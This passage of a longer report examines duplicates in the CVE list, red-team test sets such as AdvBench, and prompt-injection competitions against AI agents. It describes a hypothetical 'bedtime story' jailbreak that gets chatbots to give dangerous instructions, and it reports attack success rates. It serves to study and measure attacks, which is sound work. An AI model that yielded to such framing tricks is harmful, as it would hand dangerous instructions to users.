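When someone withdraws a CVE ID, the number stays on the public list with a note explaining why, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. No AI incident catalog makes this so easy. The CVE Program also has more detailed rules than the AIID about what deserves a separate entry, and software flaws should be easier to count than AI incidents. Engineers can often compare two flaws by reading the code, but an editor comparing two news stories has only what the journalists reported. If duplicates are hard to control in the CVE list, they are probably at least as hard to control in a catalog of AI incidents.

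### How a flaw gets an ID

The CVE program delegates numbering to nearly 500 organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each with a stated scope. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams, security researchers and companies that run bug bounties.

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the product's supplier, the first chance to assign an ID. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the flaw exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the ID. The other CNA may be one of last resort, such as MITRE, the nonprofit that is also the program's secretariat.

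CNAs decide how many IDs to assign to a report mainly by asking whether the flaws are "independently fixable". If a programmer could fix one flaw without fixing the other, each should get its own ID. If one error occurs only when another does, the two count as one flaw.

The rules also set defaults for CNAs that are unsure, and two of the three make the list longer. A CNA that can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign a single ID. If it can't tell whether several products share the same faulty code, it should assign one ID for each product. If it still can't decide a hard case after an honest effort, it should assign an ID anyway, so that people have a name for the problem.

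Suppose a library for opening image files has a flaw, and a web browser, a photo editor and a printer all include that library. The flaw gets one ID, which the three products share. When the browser's developers switch to the repaired library, their update doesn't count as a new flaw, and their security notice should cite the library's ID. Small changes to the facts give different totals:

| What the CNA knows | CVE IDs |
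|---|---:|
| All three products include the library's faulty code | 1 |
| The library has two flaws that a programmer could fix separately | 2 |
| There is a safe way to use the library, but all three products use it unsafely | 3 |
| It isn't clear whether the three products share the faulty code | 3 |

In the last row, a CNA can create duplicates by following the rules, because two of the three IDs are redundant if the products turn out to share the code. Three companies can also create duplicates if each assigns the flaw its own ID without consulting the others.

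Earlier rules were even more tolerant of duplicates. Under the CVE Program's 2018 page *CVE Counting Rules*, a CNA that was unsure whether a flaw already had an ID was to assign a new one. Under the current rules, CNAs are to take reasonable steps to catch repeated requests, for example by asking whether the person has already applied to another CNA. Rule changes don't apply to existing IDs, so the list contains records made under several sets of rules.

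### Correcting a mistake

A CNA can merge two IDs, split one into several or reject one. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, also from 2018, explains how to merge duplicates. The CNA keeps the ID that people cite most often and moves the information from the others into it. If two IDs are cited equally often, the CNA generally keeps the one the vendor chooses, then the one that has been public longer, and finally the one with the lower number. It marks the other IDs as rejected and refers readers to the one it kept.

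Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51386* (2026) shows the record that remains after a duplicate is rejected. MITRE reserved this ID on 7 June 2026 and rejected it on 20 July, with a note referring users to CVE-2026-46409. Partial duplicates are harder to fix. If one ID covers versions 1 to 3 of a product and another covers the same flaw in versions 3 to 5, the 2018 procedure keeps both IDs and removes version 3 from one of them, which ends the overlap but leaves two entries for one flaw.

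Under the policy of the CVE Program (2022), people who dispute a record first take the matter to the CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge the complaint and normally five more to decide. They can then appeal to the Root and ultimately to a Council of Roots. If there is a reasonable case on both sides, the record may get a "disputed" tag, but it stays on the list and still counts toward the total.

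### How many IDs CNAs withdraw

For runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a security researcher on the CVE Board, used the history of the public CVE files to count how often IDs labelled 2023, 2024 and 2025 were rejected. The percentages below come from his counts.

| Year in the ID | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Rejected | 603 (1.9%) | 737 (1.9%) | 1,648 (4.1%) |
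| Rejected before publication | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |
| Rejected after publication, without a dispute | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected after a dispute | 17 | 82 | 18 |
| Share of published records later rejected | 0.28% | 0.50% | 0.26% |

Beardsley writes that about 96% of the rejected 2025 IDs were never published, but his counts give 94% (1,545 of 1,648). The 96% may be a different statistic, since 96% of all 2025 records had not been rejected.

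CNAs may reject an unpublished ID because it is a duplicate, because the problem isn't a security flaw, or because they don't need the number. These rejections don't inflate a total of published flaws, but an analyst who counted every 2025 record, including rejected ones, would overcount by about 4%.

Only 103 of the roughly 38,900 published records for 2025 were later rejected, or about one in 380. Even if every one had been a duplicate, removing them would barely have changed the total. But the number of rejections doesn't show how many duplicates were published. There would be about 103 rejections if 0.3% of the published records were duplicates and CNAs caught nearly 90% of them, or if 5% were duplicates and CNAs caught only one in nineteen.

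The program's procedures make it plausible that duplicates go undetected. A CNA checks for duplicates mainly when someone asks for an ID, and the rules don't require anyone to search the published list for them afterward. If a CNA learns that it has published a duplicate, it "may" reject the record under the rules, but it doesn't have to. Beardsley also ran the audit on 7 January 2026, when people had had only days or weeks to notice duplicates from December. A better test would be to take a random sample of published records and have engineers look for others that describe the same flaws.

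Beardsley also argues that a dispute rarely leads to rejection. That was true of the 2025 IDs, of which 120 still had the disputed tag and CNAs had rejected only 18 after a dispute. But among the 2024 IDs, 105 still had the tag and CNAs had rejected 82 after a dispute, so rejections made up 44% of the two groups together. These figures exclude any disputes that ended with the tag's removal.

### The case against yearly totals

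Brian Martin, who blogs as Jericho, has collected records of software flaws since 1993. In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, he argues that annual CVE totals can't measure growth in the number of disclosed flaws. He wrote the piece as a draft introduction to a report by Flashpoint, which sells access to a rival database, VulnDB. That gives him a reason to criticize CVE, but few people have as much experience counting vulnerabilities.

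The CVE Program published 48,175 records in 2025, while VulnDB tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities in the same period. Martin concludes from this gap that at least 4,000 of the CVE IDs "do not represent distinct vulnerabilities". That conclusion is too strong, because some of the gap may come from dates. If a CNA publishes a record in 2025 for a flaw disclosed in 2022, the record describes a real and distinct flaw, but VulnDB would count it in 2022. The gap could also understate the number of CVE IDs that don't represent distinct vulnerabilities, since VulnDB includes flaws that have no CVE ID. Subtracting one total from the other therefore doesn't give the number of duplicates.

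Martin's point about dates is stronger. The year in a CVE ID may be when someone disclosed the flaw, when the CNA published the record or when it reserved the number. In his audit, Beardsley found 40,480 records with 2025 in the ID, including rejected ones, but the program published 48,175 records during 2025. At least 7,695 of the published records, or about one in six, must have had a different year in the ID. An analyst could therefore get two different growth rates from the same records by grouping them by the year in the ID or by publication date.

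Martin also objects that CNAs divide flaws in different ways. One may see a single vulnerability in a report, another may see two, and a third may consider the whole report a duplicate. He blames MITRE for having no policy on this. That is an exaggeration, because the program's rules include the test of whether flaws can be fixed independently, but they leave each CNA to interpret it. Even specialists with a consistent policy can struggle. In Jericho's *VDB Woes* (2026), Martin recalls that debates over whether a single disclosure contained one flaw or several occupied half his team for days or weeks.

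His third complaint is that researchers "farm" CVE IDs by requesting several for the same flaw. He gives two examples:

- Someone copies a hobby web application, changes its appearance and releases it under another name. A researcher then requests a new ID for each copy, although the code is 99% identical.
- Several researchers find the same flaw in a home router. One describes it by the faulty function, another by the input that triggers it and a third by the web address involved, so even an experienced analyst may not notice the match.

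The IDs for the copied application are clear duplicates, because the copies share the faulty code. But doubtful cases get separate IDs by default, and someone who disguises a copy or doesn't mention its source can benefit from that. Researchers may have requested the router IDs in good faith, because different people can find the same flaw independently.

Martin says duplicates have been a growing problem over the last two years but doesn't count them. Schloegel and colleagues also found CVE farming but didn't estimate its rate. So there is good evidence that CVE farming exists, but not that it accounts for much of the total.

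New CNAs can also change the total sharply. Wordfence and Patchstack, two WordPress security companies, became CNAs in June 2021. By Martin's figures, the annual total rose 23%, from 26,235 in 2020 to 32,365 in 2021, then fell by 591 in 2022. By 2025, Patchstack was publishing more CVE records than any other CNA, followed by VulDB (a separate database from VulnDB) and the Linux kernel team. The Stack reports that Jerry Gamblin, who analyzes CVE data at Cisco, also found a shift away from the big software vendors that once dominated the list of top CNAs.

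The CVE list is also missing many flaws. VulnDB holds more than 116,000 vulnerabilities without a CVE ID, compared with just over 300,000 published CVE records. Those figures cover many years, so they can't be compared directly with the 4,000 questionable IDs from 2025. If VulnDB's count is roughly right, CVE entries would outnumber known flaws only if a very large number of them were duplicates.

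### A warning from the list's own editor

Martin made a similar argument in 2013 with Steve Christey, then the CVE editor at MITRE. Their white paper, *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), noted that academics, journalists and security companies often drew statistics from databases such as CVE. According to the abstract of their talk at the Black Hat security conference (Black Hat, *Buying into the Bias*, 2013), people used these statistics to show trends and even to decide which of two competing products was safer. The abstract calls most such analyses "faulty or just pure hogwash".

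Jericho's *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), a blog post about the talk, says the two speakers showed how a single researcher could significantly change the statistics. If one person spends a month testing a neglected product, its vulnerability count jumps even though the product has become no less secure. The AIID has the same weakness, since Atherton's search of the Kosovo press produced a tenth of one quarter's new entries.

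One of the speakers edited the CVE list. If its maintainers had cared mostly about the prestige of a large total, their editor would have had little reason to tell a conference that people were misusing it. One talk doesn't show what every CNA thought, but it is rare direct evidence of how someone in charge of a catalog viewed its size.

### curl refuses an ID

Disputes over individual IDs show how much discretion a CNA has. curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and its code runs in perhaps thirty billion installations. The project became a CNA partly to stop outsiders from assigning IDs to problems that its developers didn't consider real. It has since published 57 IDs. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the first challenge to one of the project's decisions in *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se).

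The bug involved website certificates, which show that a server is entitled to use a particular name. A wildcard certificate for example.com covers names such as shop.example.com. A mistake in curl's code meant that such a certificate could also match ".example.com", with nothing before the dot. The team fixed the mistake on 8 December 2025 and then discussed whether it should get a CVE ID.

Stenberg's team decided that the issue didn't need a CVE ID. The internet's naming system doesn't allow names that start with a dot, so an attack would normally require someone to have changed the settings on the victim's computer. The attacker would also have to run an impostor server with the right kind of wildcard certificate. Stenberg says the team grades a few such issues "lower than LOW" and leaves them without an ID. In his view, an unnecessary ID makes work for security teams around the world,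 who have to read the warning and may have to update their software.

The person who reported the bug disagreed and appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026. Stenberg doesn't give the reporter's reasons in detail, but there was a reasonable case for an ID. The bug could make a security check accept a server it should have rejected. Under the CNA rules, an organization should assign an ID when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, with no exception for very small risks, and undecided CNAs should lean toward assigning one. But the rules exclude bugs with no security impact, and the curl team wasn't undecided.

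MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons again in May and in June. On 24 June, it ruled that the bug would not get an ID, citing the team's argument that an attacker would already need privileged access to the computer. The process took more than four months. If that is typical, Beardsley's audit may have found few disputes partly because few people have the patience to pursue one.

Stenberg wonders why the reporter wanted an ID so badly but declines to speculate. Schloegel and colleagues found in their survey that CVE IDs can help an academic career, but Stenberg's account doesn't establish that this reporter had that motive. The curl team may also have had an interest in the outcome, since a company or project that assigns CVE IDs to its own flaws may prefer a shorter list. Appealing to MITRE offers some protection against projects withholding IDs for that reason, but only if someone outside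 the project knows about the bug and is willing to wait.

### The Linux kernel numbers almost everything

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, made the opposite choice when they became a CNA in February 2024. According to the kernel's documentation, the team that assigns CVE IDs is deliberately "overly cautious" and gives one to any bug fix that might matter for security. The kernel controls everything else on a computer, so almost any bug in it could be useful to an attacker, and developers often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it. If they waited for proof before assigning an ID, users might postpone an important update because it didn't have one.

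Martin objects that the kernel team knows some of its IDs don't represent vulnerabilities. The team's policy also imposes the burden that worries Stenberg. It is in some tension with the CNA rules too, under which organizations should assign IDs to vulnerabilities, not fixes. The kernel team starts with a list of fixes and looks for those that might have closed a vulnerability. In the team's defense, CNAs should also assign an ID under those rules when they can't reach a clear decision, and kernel developers face that situation constantly.

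An analyst should remove IDs for harmless bugs before calculating entries per flaw, as with composite narratives, even though these IDs aren't duplicates. Nobody knows how many of the kernel's IDs are for harmless bugs, because someone would have to determine whether each bug was exploitable, and the kernel team adopted its policy to avoid that work.

The number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release has grown quickly. In August 2026, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman published a graph of CVE IDs per release. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), on the Russian site linux.org.ru, developers fixed about 500 in each release from 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 in 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2. When someone asked whether these were new flaws or repairs, Kroah-Hartman replied, "Fixed." A headline about thousands of vulnerabilities in the latest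 kernel could easily suggest that they were new.

The curl bug would probably have received an ID under the kernel's policy, because its fix changed a security check that an attacker might conceivably exploit. Many kernel bugs would probably not have received one under curl's policy. So the difference between curl's 57 IDs and the kernel's thousands is weak evidence of which program is safer, even before allowing for the kernel's far greater size.

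### AI tools find the same bugs at once

The CVE total more than doubled in 2026. On 14 November, the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 records for the year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 the previous afternoon. Forecasters hadn't expected so many. Computer Weekly reports that in February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a professional association, predicted around 60,000 for the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) puts its mid-year projection at about 66,000.

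Much of the increase came late in the year. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, listed 57,883 published records for the first eight months. If it counts records the same way as CVE.ICU, CNAs published nearly 40,000 more in the following ten or eleven weeks.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in CVEs to people searching code with AI tools. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to CNAs clearing their backlogs, more security notices on GitHub and growth in the amount of software. Zero Day Clock adds that more organizations can now issue IDs.

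Duplication alone is very unlikely to explain the doubling. If the 2025 list had contained no duplicates, flaws in the 2026 list would need to average two IDs each for the number of distinct flaws to have stayed the same. Nobody has reported a duplication rate close to that. More likely, AI tools have raised the share of existing flaws that people find and record. Some may have been in the code for years.

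AI tools have nevertheless caused a large increase in duplicate reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes figures from Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer. Over the two years to March 2026, reports to the kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day, at least an elevenfold increase. Most described real bugs, but researchers with similar tools kept finding the same ones, and sorting through the duplicates overwhelmed the maintainers.

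The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that when people use AI to find bugs, several researchers often find the same one on the same day. Developers normally keep a serious flaw private until they have a fix, so that attackers can't exploit it first. But if several researchers can find a flaw on the same day, an attacker with the same tools can probably find it too. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, therefore proposed in May 2026 that any security bug found by AI should be public (exchange quoted in Peisach 2026, *Documentation*).

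The kernel's rules now follow that principle. As Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, a researcher who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public from the start. The fix goes to the open mailing lists, while the code that triggers the bug goes only to the maintainers. Researchers must send one report first and wait for confirmation that it is in good shape before sending more. Maintainers will probably drop a report if its author doesn't answer their questions within seven days. Public fixes may reduce duplicates, because the next researcher can see that someone has already dealt with the bug.

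These duplicate reports don't have to result in duplicate CVE IDs. If ten people report the same kernel bug, the maintainers make one fix and the team assigns it one ID. The extra nine reports take up the maintainers' time but don't add to the CVE total. Duplicate IDs are a greater risk for products without their own CNA, such as a router from a company that doesn't respond to reports. Researchers may apply to different CNAs, and each CNA may assign an ID because it sees only one request.

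The CVE Program responded to this risk in its August 2026 rules by adding an instruction that CNAs should coordinate before assigning a CVE ID to a flaw that is already public. It is too early to know whether this works, and it will be hard to judge from the rejection rate. Better coordination should lower the rate by preventing some duplicates, but it should also raise it by helping CNAs find old ones.

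### Changes at the National Vulnerability Database

Many security teams use CVE records through the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds information such as severity scores. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that the agency had asked how it should modernize the database for an era of AI-assisted research. NIST accepted comments until 13 October, and one of its main questions was how AI could help, according to *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026). One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek), proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

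NIST could make duplicates easier to notice by changing its database, the NVD, for example to describe affected products more consistently. But it can't remove duplicates from the CVE list this way, because the CNAs decide whether to reject or merge IDs.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE Program, is trying to improve the program's records. In September 2026, it published a white paper, "CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework", which sets out four dimensions of quality (gHale, 2026, *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*). *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the white paper as a response to rising volumes. The slogan "Quality Era" suggests that CISA now sees little prestige in having more records.

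### What counts as one flaw in an AI model

The CVE rules forbid CNAs from refusing an ID solely because a product uses AI. An ordinary programming error in a chatbot's website or in the software that runs a model therefore counts like any other. It is much less clear what to do about a weakness in the model itself.

Suppose a user can get three chatbots from different companies to give dangerous instructions by asking for them in the form of a bedtime story. The user tries 200 wordings of the request, and every one works on all three. A registry could count this in several ways:

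| What gets an entry | Entries |
|---|---:|
| The bedtime-story technique | 1 |
| Each model that it works on | 3 |
| Each wording | 200 |
| Each combination of wording and model | 600 |

The test of independent fixability is inconclusive here. A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines, but a company usually responds to a prompt like this by training the model further or adding a filter. That change might block only 150 of the 200 wordings. When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules let a CNA treat what remains, in this case the other 50 wordings, as either a new flaw or part of the old one. If the company couldn't have known in advance which wordings its fix would block, the rule for doubtful cases favors one ID for all 200.

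The rule for cases where shared code is in doubt favors the opposite result. Three companies that trained their models separately would probably get three IDs, even if all three models had learned the weakness from similar text. Two companies that adapted the same freely available model are more like the browser and the photo editor that share an image library, which suggests one ID. But the CVE rules don't mention model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Further training changes those numbers, and the rules don't define when an adapted model stops being a copy.

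A CNA might also decide that the bedtime story doesn't qualify for an ID. The program covers only flaws that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or that violate a security policy. Under its rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method generally isn't a vulnerability, and a chatbot's safety filter could easily fit that description. If the same trick made the chatbot reveal another customer's emails, the case for an ID would be much stronger.

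Registries that specialize in AI can include failures that CVE leaves out. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts ethical and performance problems as well as security flaws. It records a way in which an AI system fails as a vulnerability, and each example or measurement of that failure as a report. In one example from its documentation, the vulnerability is gender bias in one version of BERT, an older Google language model, and two reports measure that bias with different methods. A second test of the same model therefore does not add a second vulnerability. But if AVID applied the same approach to other models with the same bias, each model would add a new vulnerability, and the total would depend partly on how many models people had tested.

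Missing entries may be a bigger problem than duplicates for these registries. Most popular chatbots run on their developers' servers, so a company can fix a weakness without asking its customers to install anything. The CVE rules encourage disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when other people need to act, but after a repair on a server, often nobody seems to need to do anything. The weakness may never appear in any registry unless an outside researcher has already published it.

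## Duplicates in red-team leaderboards and test sets

If someone put the 200 wordings of the bedtime-story request into a test set instead of a registry, the repetition inside the set would make it look much larger than it is, and one trick would dominate the score. The test set could also be contaminated. If a developer trained a model on 100 of the wordings, the model might refuse the other 100 because they are near-copies of its training data, and its score would be better than its behavior on new requests.

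Repetition and contamination can occur separately in a test set. Researchers can correct repetition by merging similar prompts or giving each one less weight. To correct contamination, they have to remove the test prompts from the training data or write new ones.

### How much a repeated prompt is worth

Ten versions of one request tell a researcher less than ten unrelated requests, but usually more than one. How much more depends on how often the versions get the same result. If a test set has n prompts in groups of m similar ones, and the results within a group correlate by ρ, then

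**effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to sets of attack prompts. The denominator is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview ten neighbors instead of ten people from different towns.

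For 500 prompts in groups of 10 with ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The set therefore carries about as much information as 500 / 8.2 ≈ 61 independent prompts.

| Correlation within groups of 10 (ρ) | Effective size of 500 prompts |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 91 |
| 0.8 | 61 |
| 1 | 50 |

Even a weak correlation reduces the set's effective size by almost half. If attacks succeed on 10% of the prompts, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points with 500 independent prompts and 7.5 points with 61. With an effective size of 61, a model that scored 10% could easily be no safer than one that scored 14%.

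Repetition matters even more when a model passes every test. A model that fails on 1% of such requests has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 independent prompts without a failure, but about a 54% chance of getting through 61. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs 299 independent prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in this kind of calculation gives only an approximation, but a tester who ignores the repetition will still be too confident.

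Because ρ can't be determined from the text of the prompts, *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures redundancy both by how similar the prompts are and by how similarly they rank a group of models. The two measures can disagree. A model may answer one version of a request and refuse another that differs by a word. The same filter may also block two requests that have no words in common.

Developers rarely publish enough to calculate the effective size. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found that none reported how strongly results correlated. The one for Anthropic's Claude 2 describes 328 prompts with five sampled responses each, or 1,640 responses in total, but the five responses to one prompt are hardly independent. The disclosure reports that four prompts produced a harmful response but not how many responses were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user would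 have received a harmful one.

Statisticians can also correct the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group as one observation if its results always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated. The method works poorly when there are few groups. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the usual confidence intervals failed on small evaluations with related questions, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the grouping was reliable at every size. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the customary minimum. The 500 prompts in the example form 50 groups.

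### Repeated requests in AdvBench and later sets

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is among the most widely used test sets in safety research. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, explains that a language model wrote the requests. The researchers wrote 50 examples, then repeatedly showed the model five of them at random and asked for ten more. Producing 520 requests this way took at least 52 rounds, all based on the same 50 examples, so some repetition was almost inevitable.

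Other researchers noticed the duplication within months. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 AdvBench requests, or 4.6% of the set, as slight variations of one question about building a bomb. The count seems to come from a search for the word "bomb", so a few of the 24 may ask for something else. But if they are all versions of one question, they badly distort the score. A model that answered all 24 and refused everything else would fail on 4.6% of the set. If the 24 counted as one request, it would fail on 1 of 497, or 0.2%.

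The most thorough recent audit is by Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*. They compared every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench, a later set with 400 text requests. They labeled a request as duplicated if it was similar enough to at least one other. For comparison, they ran the same check on samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

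| Test set | Similarity required | Requests labeled as duplicated |
|---|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | 0.99 | more than 11% |
| AdvBench | 0.95 | more than 45% |
| AdvBench | 0.85 | about 89% |
| GSM8K, same size as AdvBench | 0.85 | about 6% |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 16% |
| GSM8K, same size as HarmBench | 0.85 | 3.5% |

AdvBench is clearly repetitive, but the table doesn't give the number of distinct requests. At a threshold of 0.95, about 234 of the 520 requests have a close neighbor. Merging them would leave about 403 requests if they all came in pairs, or about 287 if they formed one large group. The choice of threshold matters even more, since the duplicated share rises from 11% to 89% as the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.85.

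The lower threshold probably catches some requests that are worded alike but ask for different things. AdvBench requests are short and often begin the same way, for example by asking for a tutorial, so two requests for tutorials on unrelated crimes may get a high similarity score. Arithmetic problems have more varied wording because they involve different people and objects. The 45% at the stricter threshold is better evidence of real repetition.

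Two months after the audit, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) still described AdvBench as having "520 distinct harmful behaviors". As with the MIT repository's "unique" risks, other people added a claim of distinctness to a count of entries.

Several teams have deliberately built smaller test sets, though they could have advertised much larger ones. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has just 100 harmful requests, chosen to differ from one another. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), researchers sorted the requests in ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found far too many about subjects such as fraud and hacking, and too few about self-harm. They removed duplicates, wrote new requests for the neglected categories and kept ten for each category, or 440 in all. For *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), researchers pooled more than 22,000 harmful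 prompts and used clustering software to pick a representative subset.

Smaller sets can still overlap with each other. Of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. A developer who reports good results on all three sets has tested some requests twice. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) compared 250 AdvBench requests with HarmBench and found no copies, but it found requests with related aims and so does not call the sets independent. Kaur also judges that AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow and partly redundant range of requests.

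### A case where duplicates changed the result

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, checked their own test set of 200 questions about chemical and biological hazards for duplicates. No two questions were identical, but they compared overlapping strings of eight characters and found that 38 questions were close copies of others, leaving 162 effectively distinct questions. All the copies were among 66 questions taken from one existing benchmark on laboratory protocols, and the largest group had 12 versions of the same question.

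The team calculates that a margin of error based on 200 independent questions should be slightly wider, by a factor of √(200/162) ≈ 1.11. They also argue that duplication shouldn't shift the average result, which would be true if the copied questions were typical of the set.

The duplicates made Claude Opus 4.5 look less cautious than it was on distinct questions. The team recalculated each result, counting every group of copies as one question. The share of questions that got no usable answer, because the model refused or a filter blocked the reply, rose from 23.0% (46 of 200) to 28.4% (46 of 162). Since the count stayed at 46, all the unanswered questions must have been ones without a near-copy, and every version of the repeated questions must have received a usable answer.

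The order of the twelve models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new results. In this set, repetition distorted the measured risk much more than the ranking. A set with more copies, or with copies that one developer's models handled unusually well, could also change the ranking.

### Attempts, successes and weaknesses in competitions

Public red-team competitions invite people to make AI models break their rules, and they produce very large numbers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one with about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants, and more than 62,000 successes against 22 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Its results come at several levels:

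| What is counted in the later competition | Number |
|---|---:|
| Chats in which someone tried an attack | 271,588 |
| Attacks submitted for judging | 67,634 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |
| Successful attacks chosen for a new test set | 2,679 |

A headline writer could choose any of these figures. The organizers calculate each model's success rate by dividing successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%.

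Successes fell from 62,000 to 8,648 mostly because people made far fewer attempts in the later competition. Successes per attempt were almost the same, at about 3.4% and 3.2%, so the drop doesn't mean that AI agents became seven times safer. The tasks, models and rules differed, so the similarity in rates may be a coincidence.

The later competition's organizers removed only exact duplicates before they reported any results. They computed a fingerprint of each attack's text and discarded repeats against the same model in the same scenario. Changing a single character produces a new fingerprint, so a participant who altered one comma could get a second success for essentially the same attack. Text that worked on five models counted five times, which is reasonable for comparing models but not for counting weaknesses.

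There were at most 533 combinations of model and scenario, so the 8,648 successes average at least 16 per combination. Some combinations had none, so others had many more. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. The number of distinct weaknesses is therefore probably far below 8,648, but nobody has counted them.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing. If the models had only a few weaknesses and each could count only once, later attempts should have added less. Either the models have a great many weaknesses or participants kept scoring with variations on the same ones. In both cases, a longer competition would have produced a bigger total from the same models.

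When the organizers turned the results into a test set, they took no more than nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This limit doesn't remove near-duplicates, but it prevents one easy scenario from filling the set. The earlier competition allows a cruder measure that counts each broken rule once, however many times the model broke it. Participants eventually got every model to break every rule in the test, so all 22 models scored 100%. This measure therefore hides the difference between a model that failed once and one that failed thousands of times.

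Attempts aren't independent either. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last, has run only one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning. In the later competition, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. If one person's work on one model counts as a trial, the 271,588 chats amount to roughly 2,000 trials. A margin of error based on the number of chats would be much too narrow.

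### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW, from a startup of the same name, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. It looks for flaws in ordinary websites and not in AI models, but its record is useful because the company published what happened to its reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives a total of nearly 1,060 submissions. The categories add up to 1,044:

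| Outcome | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed by the customer | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Customers had accepted 433 reports, or 41% of the total. Of the 886 they had dealt with, they had accepted 49% and marked 23% as duplicates. XBOW writes in the same article that program owners confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue, but the table lists 453 submissions as duplicate, informative or not applicable.

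The press mostly used the biggest figure. Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*, cited "more than 1,000 vulnerability reports", which is accurate as a count of reports, not of vulnerabilities. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* put the number of vulnerabilities at 285, without explaining how that figure relates to XBOW's own. Counts of the flaws XBOW found range from 130 to more than 1,000, depending on the source and the definition.

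The duplicates did little to put XBOW in first place. HackerOne bases its main ranking on reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report that the customer accepts earns 7 points, plus 10 to 50 more if there is a bounty. A duplicate earns at most 2 points if the flaw was still unfixed when the duplicate arrived, earns nothing if it had been fixed, and loses 5 points if it was already public. XBOW's 208 duplicates could therefore have earned at most 416 points, while its 433 accepted reports could have earned 3,031 before any bounties.

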